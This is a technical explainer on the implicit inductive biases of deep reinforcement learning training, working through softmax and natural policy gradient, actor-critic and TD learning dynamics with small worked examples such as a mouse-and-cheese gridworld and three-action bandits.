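# Implicit inductive biases of deep reinforcement learning training

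## What an implicit bias is in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, chooses the actions, and training changes the weights to increase the reward. For most tasks, many settings of the weights earn the same reward in training but behave differently elsewhere. The implicit inductive biases of a training procedure are the tendencies that determine which of these settings a training run ends at, but that nobody wrote into the training objective.

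Researchers have studied such biases at length in supervised learning, where a network learns to reproduce given answers, but they know much less about them in reinforcement learning. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) called the biases "far less understood" there. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as a fundamental challenge to find which principles determine the agents that training produces.

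### A mouse, a cheese and several equally good policies

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent receives a state (a description of the situation) and picks an action, and the environment sends back a numerical reward and the next state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. Discounting favours reaching rewards sooner. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

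A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average choice.

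A small world used in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these terms. A mouse searches a grid for a piece of cheese. Elliott and colleagues built a simplified version in which the grid is an open square of 11 by 11 cells. The mouse moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step, and the episode ends with a reward of 1 when it reaches the cheese. A mouse that arrives after $T$ steps earns a return of $\gamma^{T-1}$.

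Suppose that during training the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and the mouse starts three rows below it and two columns to its right. The shortest route takes five steps, and there are ten such routes, each with a return of $\gamma^4$. One policy moves the mouse up and then left, another moves it left and then up, and a third picks either move with equal probability whenever both bring the mouse closer to the cheese. All three have zero regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the policy's expected return.

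Suppose the cheese is now in the top row, directly above the mouse, and all three policies still head for the corner. The up-first policy reaches the cheese on the way and earns $\gamma^2$. The left-first policy misses it and earns nothing. The coin-tossing policy goes up three times in a row with probability one eighth, so it earns $\gamma^2/8$ on average. A policy that had learned to head for the cheese wherever it lies would also earn $\gamma^2$ here, and would succeed with the cheese to the right of the mouse, where all the corner-seeking policies fail. The rewards in training did not favour any of these four policies over the others.

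The mouse and the cheese can occupy the grid in $121 \times 120 = 14{,}520$ ways, and the cheese is in the corner in only 120 of them. The training reward therefore does not constrain the policy in the other 14,400 states. Occasionally placing the cheese elsewhere during training may not help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy that always pursues the corner still counts as approximately optimal if the share of layouts that separate the two goals is no larger than the shortfall from the optimum that training tolerates. The result would be goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. But their theorem shows only which policies remain possible. They note that they do not model inductive bias, so the theorem does not predict which of those policies a real run reaches.

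### Priors, regularisers and implicit biases

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit its training experience equally well. Any learner that acts in new situations has one, since its experience does not determine what to do there. Learners differ in where the bias comes from and whether it is stated explicitly.

An explicit prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, stated before the data come in. Bayes' rule then updates it:

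$$p(h\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid h)\,p(h)}{p(D)}$$

The probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $D$ is its prior probability $p(h)$, times the probability of the data if $h$ is true, divided by the overall probability of the data. Two hypotheses about the grid might be that the reward lies at the cheese and that it lies at the corner, with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. As long as the cheese stays in the corner, every episode is equally probable under both hypotheses, so their probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 however long training lasts. A single visit to an empty corner that brings no reward would rule out the corner hypothesis.

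Priors also matter when the data are informative. Murphy illustrates this with a two-armed gambling machine. The prior for one arm treats every payout probability as equally likely, while the prior for the other favours probabilities near one half. After one win on each arm, the expected payout probability is 2/3 for the first and 3/5 for the second. Since the evidence is the same for both arms, the difference comes entirely from the priors, which are explicit.

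An explicit regulariser is a term that someone adds to the training objective. Weight decay penalises large weights. An entropy bonus pays the policy for staying random. A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with the KL divergence, a directed measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, as the distance. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) sets out the standard form, in which training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. For a single choice the best policy is

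$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If "up" and "left" bring the same reward and the reference policy picks them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio stays at four to one. An entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty would make them equally likely. Either way the tie has a definite winner (or a definite draw), and the formula gives it in advance.

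Engineers also build in preferences when they set up the task. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) examines several that were standard for agents playing Atari video games, including clipping rewards to a fixed range, discounting, and repeating each action a fixed number of times. These can change the task considerably. If every non-zero reward is larger than 1 and the designer clips rewards at 1, the agent learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. Still, engineers chose each of these settings and could list them.

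An implicit bias comes from the training procedure, not from a term in the objective. In a simple supervised learning example, gradient descent on the squared error searches for two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, such that $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Infinitely many pairs fit perfectly, including $(5,0)$ and $(1,2)$. The gradient always points along the direction $(1,2)$ because the second weight has twice the effect of the first, so the weights can only move along that direction. Starting from $(0,0)$, they end at $(1,2)$, the perfect solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the ordinary length of the weight vector). Starting from $(3,0)$, they end at $(3.4, 0.8)$. Predicting the answer requires both the length and the starting point, neither of which is in the squared error.

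### The two update rules

Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning concerns two ways of changing the weights. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, by gradient ascent on the expected return. The cleanest case stores a separate score $\theta(s,a)$ for every action in every state and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. For this case Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact gradient, which leads to the update

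$$\theta_{t+1}(s,a)=\theta_t(s,a)+\eta\,\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^{\pi_t}_{\mu}(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi_t}(s,a)$$

Here $t$ counts the updates, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. The term $d^{\pi_t}_{\mu}(s)$ is the discounted fraction of time the agent spends in state $s$ under the current policy when its starting state is drawn from $\mu$, and the constant $1/(1-\gamma)$ converts this fraction into a discounted total. The last two factors are the action's current probability and its advantage.

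Because the factors multiply, learning stops if any of them is zero. In the 14,400 grid states that never occur in training, $d$ is zero, so a table of scores would keep its starting values there. But a neural network computes the scores of all states from the same weights, so updates made for the visited states also change the policy in the unvisited ones, without any rewards from those states to show whether the changes help.

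The factor $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ makes the scores of already likely actions move faster. Mei and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Two starting policies both pick the worst action 94% of the time. One gives the best action a probability of 5% and the second-best 1%, and the other swaps these two probabilities. At their learning rate of 0.4, the first update raises the score of the best action by about 0.017 when that action starts at 5%. When it starts at 1%, the update raises its score by only 0.003 and the score of the second-best action by 0.015. Mei and colleagues prove that both runs eventually converge to the best action, but every real run stops before then, so the two starts can lead to quite different final policies.

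In practice, $d$ and $A$ are unknown, so the agent estimates the gradient from sampled episodes. The simplest update raises the log-probability of each sampled action in proportion to the return that followed it.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains a value estimate instead:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\eta\,\big[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,\big]$$

The agent was in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. The sum $r+\gamma V(s')$ is the target, and the term in brackets is the error, which is the target minus the old estimate. If the estimates are 0.5 for the current cell and 0.9 for the next, with no reward, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the target is 0.891 and the current cell's estimate rises to about 0.539. When $V$ is a neural network, the update multiplies the error by the gradient of $V(s)$ with respect to the weights. To choose actions, the agent can learn $Q$ in the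 same way and take the action with the highest value.

Either rule still needs an optimiser to turn gradients into steps:

- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps along the gradient computed from a small random batch of data, downhill for an error and uphill for a return.
- Momentum steps along a running average of recent gradients.
- Adam divides that running average, separately for each weight, by the square root of a running average of squared gradients.

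The choice of optimizer can change which solution training reaches, as well as how fast it gets there. In the two-weight example, momentum from $(0,0)$ still ends at $(1,2)$. Adam's division cancels the factor of two between the gradients, so both weights take equal steps and reach $5/3$ when the error is zero. This solution also fits perfectly, but its weight vector is slightly longer.

### Why results from supervised learning do not carry over unchanged

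A supervised learner has a fixed set of examples with fixed answers, so an image that a classifier gets wrong comes up again on the next pass through the data. An agent that learns on-policy, meaning from actions sampled from its current policy, has no guarantee of seeing a situation again. Elliott and colleagues note in setting up their theory that the observations are tied to the learner whose policy generated the actions. A mouse that has drifted towards going up first seldom visits the cells along the left-first routes, so it collects little evidence about them. An early preference that doesn't affect the return can therefore persist or grow because the agent gathers little data on the alternatives.

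The proof of the minimum-length result in the two-weight example depends on one fixed error function whose gradients all lie in known directions. In control problems, the controller's actions affect which states the system reaches next, and those states also contribute to the cost. Razin and colleagues showed that policy gradient on a linear controller does not minimise the Euclidean norm, whereas gradient descent on a linear predictor does. A basic theorem of the supervised theory therefore fails in about the simplest control problem.

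The data also change during training. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, points out that as the policy improves, the distribution of visited states changes and so do the values the agent has to predict. Because there is no single dataset, a claim that training on a given dataset leads to a particular solution may hold for a short stretch of training but be of little use for the whole run.

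TD learning adds a further difficulty because its target, $r+\gamma V(s')$, includes the output of the network being trained. The update moves $V(s)$ towards the target but ignores that the same weights also determine the target. *DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) explains that the update is therefore not a proper gradient step on any well-defined objective. Theories that treat training as descent on a fixed error landscape thus assume something that TD learning lacks.

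Kumar and colleagues also argue that the implicit bias of SGD, which most researchers credit with good generalisation in supervised learning, can be harmful in reinforcement learning. They trained value networks on a fixed set of recorded Atari play, so exploration and changing data could not explain the results. With TD learning, the network's internal features for successive situations grew increasingly similar, as measured by their dot product, whereas with ordinary regression on the observed returns the dot product levelled off at a low value.

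It is less clear how much these internal changes explain poor performance. In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the related claim that agents do badly when their features collapse onto a few independent directions. They found this correlation in a narrow range of training settings, but it disappeared when they tested a broad range. The evidence that TD learning has a different implicit bias from regression is therefore stronger than the evidence that this bias explains any particular failure.

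### Where the bias enters

Gulcehre and colleagues list initialisation, architecture, randomness and the optimiser as sources of implicit bias in neural networks in general. In a reinforcement learning run, the bias enters through the starting weights, the experience the agent gathers and the update rule. The architecture affects all of these because it determines which states share weights, and so how a change for one state spreads to others.

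The starting weights determine the first policy. An agent trained from scratch starts with random weights, usually small, but a language model starts reinforcement learning with the weights of a pretrained network, called the base model. These weights already encode a great deal of behaviour.

An agent's experience depends on how it explores as well as on its policy. Murphy compares two common exploration rules when the estimated rewards of two actions are 4.9 and 5.1. A rule that acts at random one time in ten tries the action with the lower estimate 5% of the time, while a rule that applies a softmax to the estimates, at a temperature of 1, tries it 45% of the time. Two agents with the same objective and the same estimates will therefore soon collect very different data if they explore differently.

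The update rule covers the choice between policy gradient and TD learning, the optimiser, and settings such as the learning rate and batch size. It is the hardest of these influences to isolate. In an on-policy run, changing the optimiser changes the policy after the first step, and the changed policy collects different episodes. Any later difference between two agents therefore mixes the effect of the optimiser with the effect of the data. Training on fixed, recorded data, as Kumar and colleagues did, avoids this mixing but leaves out the feedback between policy and data that sets reinforcement learning apart.

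## Proofs about policy gradients: which of several optimal policies is reached

In a problem with one state and a few actions, the exact policy gradient has a short formula. Computing it requires no sampling, so the starting policy and the update rule alone determine which policy training reaches.

Suppose three actions give rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the starting policy assigns them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Any policy that never takes the third action is optimal, however it splits probability between the first two. From this start, softmax policy gradient and natural policy gradient approach different optimal policies.

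### Softmax policy gradient: the leading action takes everything

Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the current probabilities. The mean reward is $p_1+p_2=1-p_3$, so each good action has an advantage of $p_3$ and the bad action has an advantage of $-(1-p_3)$. With very small steps, each score moves at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage:

$$\dot\theta_1=p_1p_3,\qquad \dot\theta_2=p_2p_3,\qquad \dot\theta_3=-p_3(1-p_3)$$

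These rates add up to zero, so the sum of the scores never changes. The quantity $e^{-\theta_1}-e^{-\theta_2}$ never changes either. Softmax sets $p_i=e^{\theta_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the three exponentials, and therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{-\theta_1}-e^{-\theta_2}\big)=-p_1p_3e^{-\theta_1}+p_2p_3e^{-\theta_2}=-\frac{p_3}{Z}+\frac{p_3}{Z}=0$$

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the policy, so we can set the initial scores to the logarithms of the probabilities. Then $e^{-\theta_1}=2$ and $e^{-\theta_2}=10/3$, and the second stays 4/3 larger than the first throughout training. Since $e^{-\theta_1}$ is positive, $e^{-\theta_2}$ is always greater than 4/3, so $\theta_2$ stays below $\ln(3/4)$, or about −0.29, while $\theta_1$ has no such upper bound.

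Meanwhile $p_3$ falls at the rate $p_3^2\,(p_1^2+p_2^2+(1-p_3)^2)$, which is positive whenever $p_3$ is above zero. Because the sum of the scores is constant, $p_3$ can go to zero only if the score of a good action grows without limit, and only $\theta_1$ can grow without limit. The policy therefore converges to (1, 0, 0) but never reaches it, because, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out, a softmax policy becomes deterministic only as its scores go to infinity.

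A second calculation confirms the limit and covers steps of finite size. With learning rate $\eta$, each update raises $\ln(p_1/p_2)$ by exactly $\eta\,p_3(p_1-p_2)$, which is positive as long as $p_1>p_2$. Since $p_1-p_2$ never shrinks and $p_3$ falls only in proportion to $1/t$, these increments sum to infinity, so $p_2$ goes to zero.

The drift is slow, as the table shows. Time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so the last row corresponds to 25,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.4.

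| Time | Softmax policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) |
| 1 | (0.529, 0.305, 0.166) | (0.572, 0.343, 0.084) |
| 10 | (0.650, 0.293, 0.057) | (0.625, 0.375, 0.00001) |
| 100 | (0.812, 0.182, 0.006) | (0.625, 0.375, 0) |
| 1,000 | (0.924, 0.075, 0.0006) | (0.625, 0.375, 0) |
| 10,000 | (0.974, 0.026, 0.00005) | (0.625, 0.375, 0) |

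Under softmax policy gradient, the expected reward reaches 0.994 by time 100. The second good action still has a probability of 0.18 at that point and loses most of it later. In the long run, its probability falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$, while the bad action's probability falls like $1/t$. Much of the selection between the two good actions therefore happens after a plot of the expected reward would look flat.

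From a uniform start, the two good actions stay equally likely, so exact gradients lead to (0.5, 0.5, 0). This balance is unstable. From (0.334, 0.333, 0.333), the limit is again (1, 0, 0), but the first action takes about 18 million units of time to become twice as likely as the second, so in any run of practical length the policy would look like an even mixture.

### Natural policy gradient: the starting ratio survives

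Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that a step is measured by the change in the policy and not in the weights. When every action has its own score, the rescaling cancels the factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ that made likely actions move faster. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the resulting update as a multiplication of probabilities:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big)$$

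With a single state, $Q$ is the reward. Each update multiplies the probabilities of the two good actions by $e^{\eta}$ and that of the bad action by 1, then normalises. The ratio between the good actions' probabilities therefore stays at 5 to 3, and the policy converges to (0.625, 0.375, 0). This is the starting distribution conditioned on picking a good action.

After time $t$ the policy is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)t}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. This policy also solves the KL-penalised problem with reference $\pi_0$ and penalty strength $\beta=1/t$, even though the training objective contains no penalty.

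### Many states: the nearest optimal policy

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the same correspondence holds with any finite number of states. They studied natural policy gradient with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Of all the optimal policies $\Pi^*$, it converges to the one closest to the starting policy:

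$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\pi_t=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi^*}\ \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The sum weights the KL divergence in each state by $d^{\pi}(s)$, the share of time that $\pi$ spends there. In the three-action example, the distance from the starting policy is $-\ln 0.8\approx 0.22$ for (0.625, 0.375, 0) and $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ for (1, 0, 0).

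With several states, natural policy gradient no longer has to preserve the ratio between tied actions. In the example of the mouse with ten shortest routes to the corner, "up" and "left" are equally good first moves if the mouse makes no mistakes afterwards. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a starting policy that picks each of the four moves with equal probability, solving the minimisation gives a policy that goes up first about 60% of the time.

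The reason is that six of the ten shortest routes start with "up" and four start with "left". While the mouse still makes mistakes, a cell with more shortest routes ahead of it is worth slightly more, so $Q$ is higher for "up" during training, although the two moves tie at the end. The limiting policy picks each of the ten routes about equally often. It takes the route that starts with three moves up in about one episode in ten, whereas the coin-tossing policy takes it in one in eight. If the cheese were then placed directly above the mouse, the two policies would earn different returns.

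Müller and Cayci assume that the agent has a positive chance of visiting every state. The 14,400 grid states that never occur in the mouse's training violate this assumption, so the theorem gives no prediction for them.

### Actor-critic methods and the bias towards high entropy

If the starting policy is uniform, the nearest optimal policy spreads its choices as evenly as optimality allows. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) proves a related result for an agent that has to estimate values from its own experience.

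Their agent has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates $Q$ by temporal-difference learning. The critic evaluates the current policy for a while and averages its estimates. The actor then adds a multiple of the critic's weights to its own. When each state has its own entry in a table, this is the natural policy gradient update with an estimated $Q$. The agent has no entropy bonus or forced exploration, and it learns from one unbroken stream of experience, so it has no resets to move it out of a bad region.

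The theorem compares the agent with the maximum-entropy optimal policy $\bar\pi$, which chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in every state. With $k$ actions, every policy $\pi_i$ along the way satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)\;\le\;\ln k+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where the divergence is an average over the states that $\bar\pi$ visits. This bound does most of the work in the proof. A policy that stays within a fixed distance of $\bar\pi$ keeps trying all the optimal actions, so it keeps moving through the whole environment. The critic therefore sees enough to estimate $Q$ well, and good estimates keep the next policy within the same distance.

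The assumptions are strong. There are finitely many states, the policy weights start at zero (which makes the first policy uniform), and the expected reward and expected next state are linear functions of the features of the state and action. At least one optimal policy must be able to get from any state to any other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent also needs $1/\varepsilon^{16}$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value, or $10^{16}$ samples for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The bound holds with probability at least $1-t^{-1/8}$ after $t$ actor updates, so a 90% guarantee takes 100 million updates.

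The bound is also loose. For four actions and $\gamma=0.9$ it equals 101.4, and the probability of one of two tied actions could fall to around $e^{-200}$ without violating it. Hu and colleagues call this a weak implicit bias, as opposed to a strong one that identifies the limit. The theorem does rule out a tied action's probability shrinking towards zero as training continues, which happens to the second action under softmax policy gradient.

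"High entropy" is also a slightly misleading name for the bias. The exact results show that training favors policies near the starting policy, which is uniform when the weights start at zero. If the starting probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), natural policy gradient keeps the first action more likely than the other optimal action instead of evening out the two.

### What sampling noise changes

An agent that samples its actions gets only a noisy estimate of the gradient. If its policy starts uniform, the good actions stay exactly tied until the first rewarded sample. If the agent samples the first action and applies softmax policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.4, the policy moves from one third each to about (0.43, 0.29, 0.29). The first action is then more likely than either of the others to be sampled next.

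*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this process to a Pólya urn, where each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour, so early luck has a lasting effect on the mixture. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) analysed updates for language models that would preserve the ratio between correct answers if the gradient were exact. With batches of $B$ samples, noise proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$ makes the ratio drift randomly until one answer or a small group dominates. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) calls such narrowing among correct solutions in language models mode collapse.

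Noise harms natural policy gradient more than it harms softmax policy gradient. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of natural policy gradient in which the agent samples one action, divides its reward by its probability, multiplies by the learning rate, and adds the result to that action's score. Dividing by the probability makes the estimate correct on average, but it also makes the score jump when a rare action is sampled. In the three-action example with a learning rate of 0.4, sampling the second action once raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.62.

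These jumps can make an early choice permanent. If the agent keeps sampling the same rewarded action, that action's probability approaches 1 exponentially fast. Starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the agent has about an 18% chance of sampling the first action at every update forever, and about a 9% chance of doing so with the second. More than a quarter of runs would therefore only ever sample one action. In this example the agent cannot get stuck on the third action, but only because that action's reward is exactly zero. Mei, Dai and colleagues proved that when all rewards are positive, any action, including the worst, has a positive probability of being sampled forever.

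Softmax policy gradient commits to an action more slowly. If the agent keeps sampling one action, the probability of the others falls only like $1/t$, slowly enough that the agent is certain to try another eventually. The same 2021 paper proves that this method still converges to an optimum in probability. It also proves a general trade-off. An update rule that cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones in advance either reaches an optimum with certainty, at a rate no better than $1/t$, or converges faster with some chance of failure. Mei and colleagues use this to explain why popular methods based on the natural gradient, such as TRPO and PPO, give such different results with different random seeds. Their proofs assume noise-free rewards, so all the randomness comes from the choice of actions.

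The policy that training reaches can even depend on the baseline, a number the agent subtracts from the reward before each update, although the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) considers two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. The worse action then has an adjusted reward of 1, so sampling it raises its probability, and some runs of natural policy gradient settle on it permanently. Larger steps make this more likely. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that a baseline equal to the policy's own value restores convergence to an optimum, and attributes much of the benefit to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance.

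### Starting near a wrong action

So far, the starting policy has determined which optimal action wins. It also determines how long a suboptimal action can hold on.

Mei and colleagues proved in 2020 that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients, a learning rate of 0.4 and $K$ actions falls short of the best reward by at most $5K^2/t$ after $t$ updates from a uniform start. With three actions, the shortfall is at most 0.01 after 4,500 updates. From other starts, the constant in the bound depends on the lowest probability that the best action reaches during training, which can be tiny.

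In their example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the run that starts with the best action more probable than the second-best is close to the optimum after 100 updates. When those two starting probabilities are swapped, the policy first comes to favor the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

The worst action causes the delay. Suppose the policy has reached (0.01, 0.95, 0.04). The worst action still keeps the mean reward at 0.869, below the second action's reward of 0.9, so the second action has a small positive advantage of 0.031. Each action's score rises at a rate equal to its advantage times its probability, which is 0.029 for the second action. The best action has an advantage of 0.131 but a probability of only 0.01, so its rate is 0.0013. The second action's score therefore rises 22 times as fast, and the policy moves further from the best action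 while its expected reward improves.

With many states, such delays can compound. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs environments in which the number of updates needed to converge grows as the number of states raised to a power that is itself exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$, even with exact gradients and a seemingly harmless starting policy.

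Sampling noise does not reliably move a policy off a wrong action once the policy has concentrated on it. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2022) showed that both the expected gradient and its variance vanish as a policy concentrates on one action. The usual estimator multiplies the reward signal by the difference between the sampled action and the policy's action probabilities. That difference is almost zero when the policy nearly always picks the sampled action. The paper's alternative estimator changes only the sampled action's score. It has the same average as the usual estimator when the baseline is exact, but reward noise now moves the policy at random until it leaves the wrong action. Garg and colleagues list pretraining on a different task as one way an agent can start out concentrated on a wrong action.

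Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, instead remove the cause of the delay. Their method gives each action's contribution a weight that depends on its advantage times its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. Rare actions with negative advantages then count for very little. In the limiting version, they don't count at all. For a policy concentrated on a wrong action $j$, Mei and Osband bound the time until the best action catches up, or the policy leaves the neighbourhood of $j$, by

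$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(a^*)}$$

Here $a^*$ is the best action, $\Delta$ is how much more reward it gives than $j$, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the total starting probability of all actions other than $j$. The best action must have at least $1/K$ of $\varepsilon_0$. Mei and Osband describe the bound as logarithmic. It is logarithmic in the probability ratio, but the factor $1/\varepsilon_0$ matters more than the logarithm when the policy is very concentrated. If $\varepsilon_0 = 0.001$, this factor multiplies the bound by a thousand.

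Escaping a wrong action faster does not determine which of several optimal actions the policy reaches. Mei and Osband assume distinct rewards, or a unique optimal policy when there are many states, so their theorems don't cover ties. In the three-action example, their limiting rule multiplies all the softmax rates by $p_3$, so the policy follows the same path towards (1, 0, 0), only more slowly. Their convergence proofs use a slightly different update, which the paper treats as interchangeable with the limiting rule. This update multiplies each probability by an exponential of its positive advantage. It preserves the 5 to 3 ratio between the first two actions, so the policy ends at a different optimum, (0.625, 0.375, 0).

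Ties between optimal actions also complicate the older convergence proofs. The 2020 paper by Mei and colleagues handles ties by tracking the total probability of all optimal actions, so it does not determine how that total is divided among them. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) questions whether the proof of the $1/t$ rate covers several optimal policies, since training may come to favor one optimal action over another. The rate does hold in the three-action example, where it follows directly from the equation for $p_3$.

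### When scores share weights

In all the tabular results, training can change the score of one action in one state without changing any other score, which a neural network can't do. Mei and Osband give an example in which this difference reverses their conclusion. A single weight sets the probability $p$ of taking a risky action in two equally likely states. The action gives a reward of 10 in one state and −100 in the other, and declining always gives 0. The expected reward is $-45p$, so the best policy never takes the action, and ordinary policy gradient finds this policy. The limiting version of their method ignores the negative advantage in the second state and converges to $p=1/11$, with an expected reward of about −4.

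They also tested the method on a network with two hidden layers that learned to recognise handwritten digits from rewards alone. They first trained the network to give the same wrong answer to every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps. After 10,000 steps of learning from rewards, ordinary policy gradient did worse the longer this pretraining had lasted, while the error of their method stayed flat. The method therefore kept its advantage in a network the theorem does not cover. But each image had only one correct answer, so the experiment could not show how either method selects among equally good answers.

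Most proofs for models with shared weights are about whether training reaches an optimum. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves convergence to the best action when the scores are linear in the actions' features, but only under conditions on how those features relate to each other. *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks* (2020) treats networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinite width, and shows under its assumptions that if training converges, it converges to a global optimum. This result does not identify which optimum training reaches when there are several.

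A small change to the three-action example shows why results about which action wins are hard to carry over to other parameterizations. Suppose the second action's score is twice a weight, $\theta_2=2w_2$, while the other two scores are weights themselves. The possible policies and the starting policy are unchanged. But the gradient with respect to $w_2$ is now twice as large, and each change in $w_2$ changes $\theta_2$ by twice as much, so $\theta_2$ moves four times as fast as before. The constant quantity becomes $e^{-\theta_1}-\tfrac14e^{-\theta_2}$, which starts at about 1.17. Now $\theta_1$ is the score that is bounded above, and the policy converges to (0, 1, 0).

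Natural policy gradient still ends at (0.625, 0.375, 0) after this change, because it measures its steps by how much the policy moves. This result holds only if the method can adjust each action's probability separately, which shared weights generally prevent. In a deep network, the features determine how strongly each weight affects each score, and training changes the features. The factor of two in the example would then vary across actions and states, and over the course of training.

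## Proofs about value learning and linear control

If the policy is fixed and every state has its own entry in a table, the moving targets of TD learning affect only the order in which the agent learns parts of the value function, and the agent still converges to the correct values. In a neural network, the early targets also shape the features, so the order can affect the solution that training reaches.

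### Local differences first, the overall level last

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared TD learning with Monte Carlo learning, which trains the estimates on complete returns. They analysed a table of values under a fixed policy, with no sampling noise and equally frequent updates for all states. Let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another, and $R^\pi$ the expected reward in each state. With very small steps, the two methods follow

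$$\text{Monte Carlo: }\ \dot V=V^\pi-V,\qquad\qquad \text{TD: }\ \dot V=R^\pi+\gamma P^\pi V-V$$

An eigenvector of $P^\pi$ is a pattern of values over the states that keeps its shape when each state's value is replaced by the average value of its successors. The pattern only shrinks or flips, by a factor $\lambda$. A pattern with $\lambda=1$ is constant from one step to the next. With $\lambda=0$, the pattern's value in one state says nothing about its expected value in the next, and with $\lambda=-1$ the expected value changes sign at every step. Under TD learning, the error along the $i$-th pattern after time $t$ is its initial size multiplied by

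$$e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda_i)\,t}$$

Monte Carlo learning multiplies the error in every pattern by $e^{-t}$ after time $t$. With $\gamma=0.99$, TD learning removes errors with $\lambda=0$ at rate 1 and errors with $\lambda=1$ at rate 0.01. Removing 99% of the error therefore takes 4.6 units of time when $\lambda=0$ and 460 when $\lambda=1$.

Suppose an agent moves to state A or state B with equal probability at every step, and receives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The correct values are 50.5 and 49.5, which combine an overall level of 50 ($\lambda=1$) with a difference of 1 between the states ($\lambda=0$). Starting from zero, TD learning reaches 2.94 and 1.94 by time 5. The difference is almost exactly right, but the level is only 5% of its correct value. Monte Carlo learning reaches 50.16 and 49.17 in the same time.

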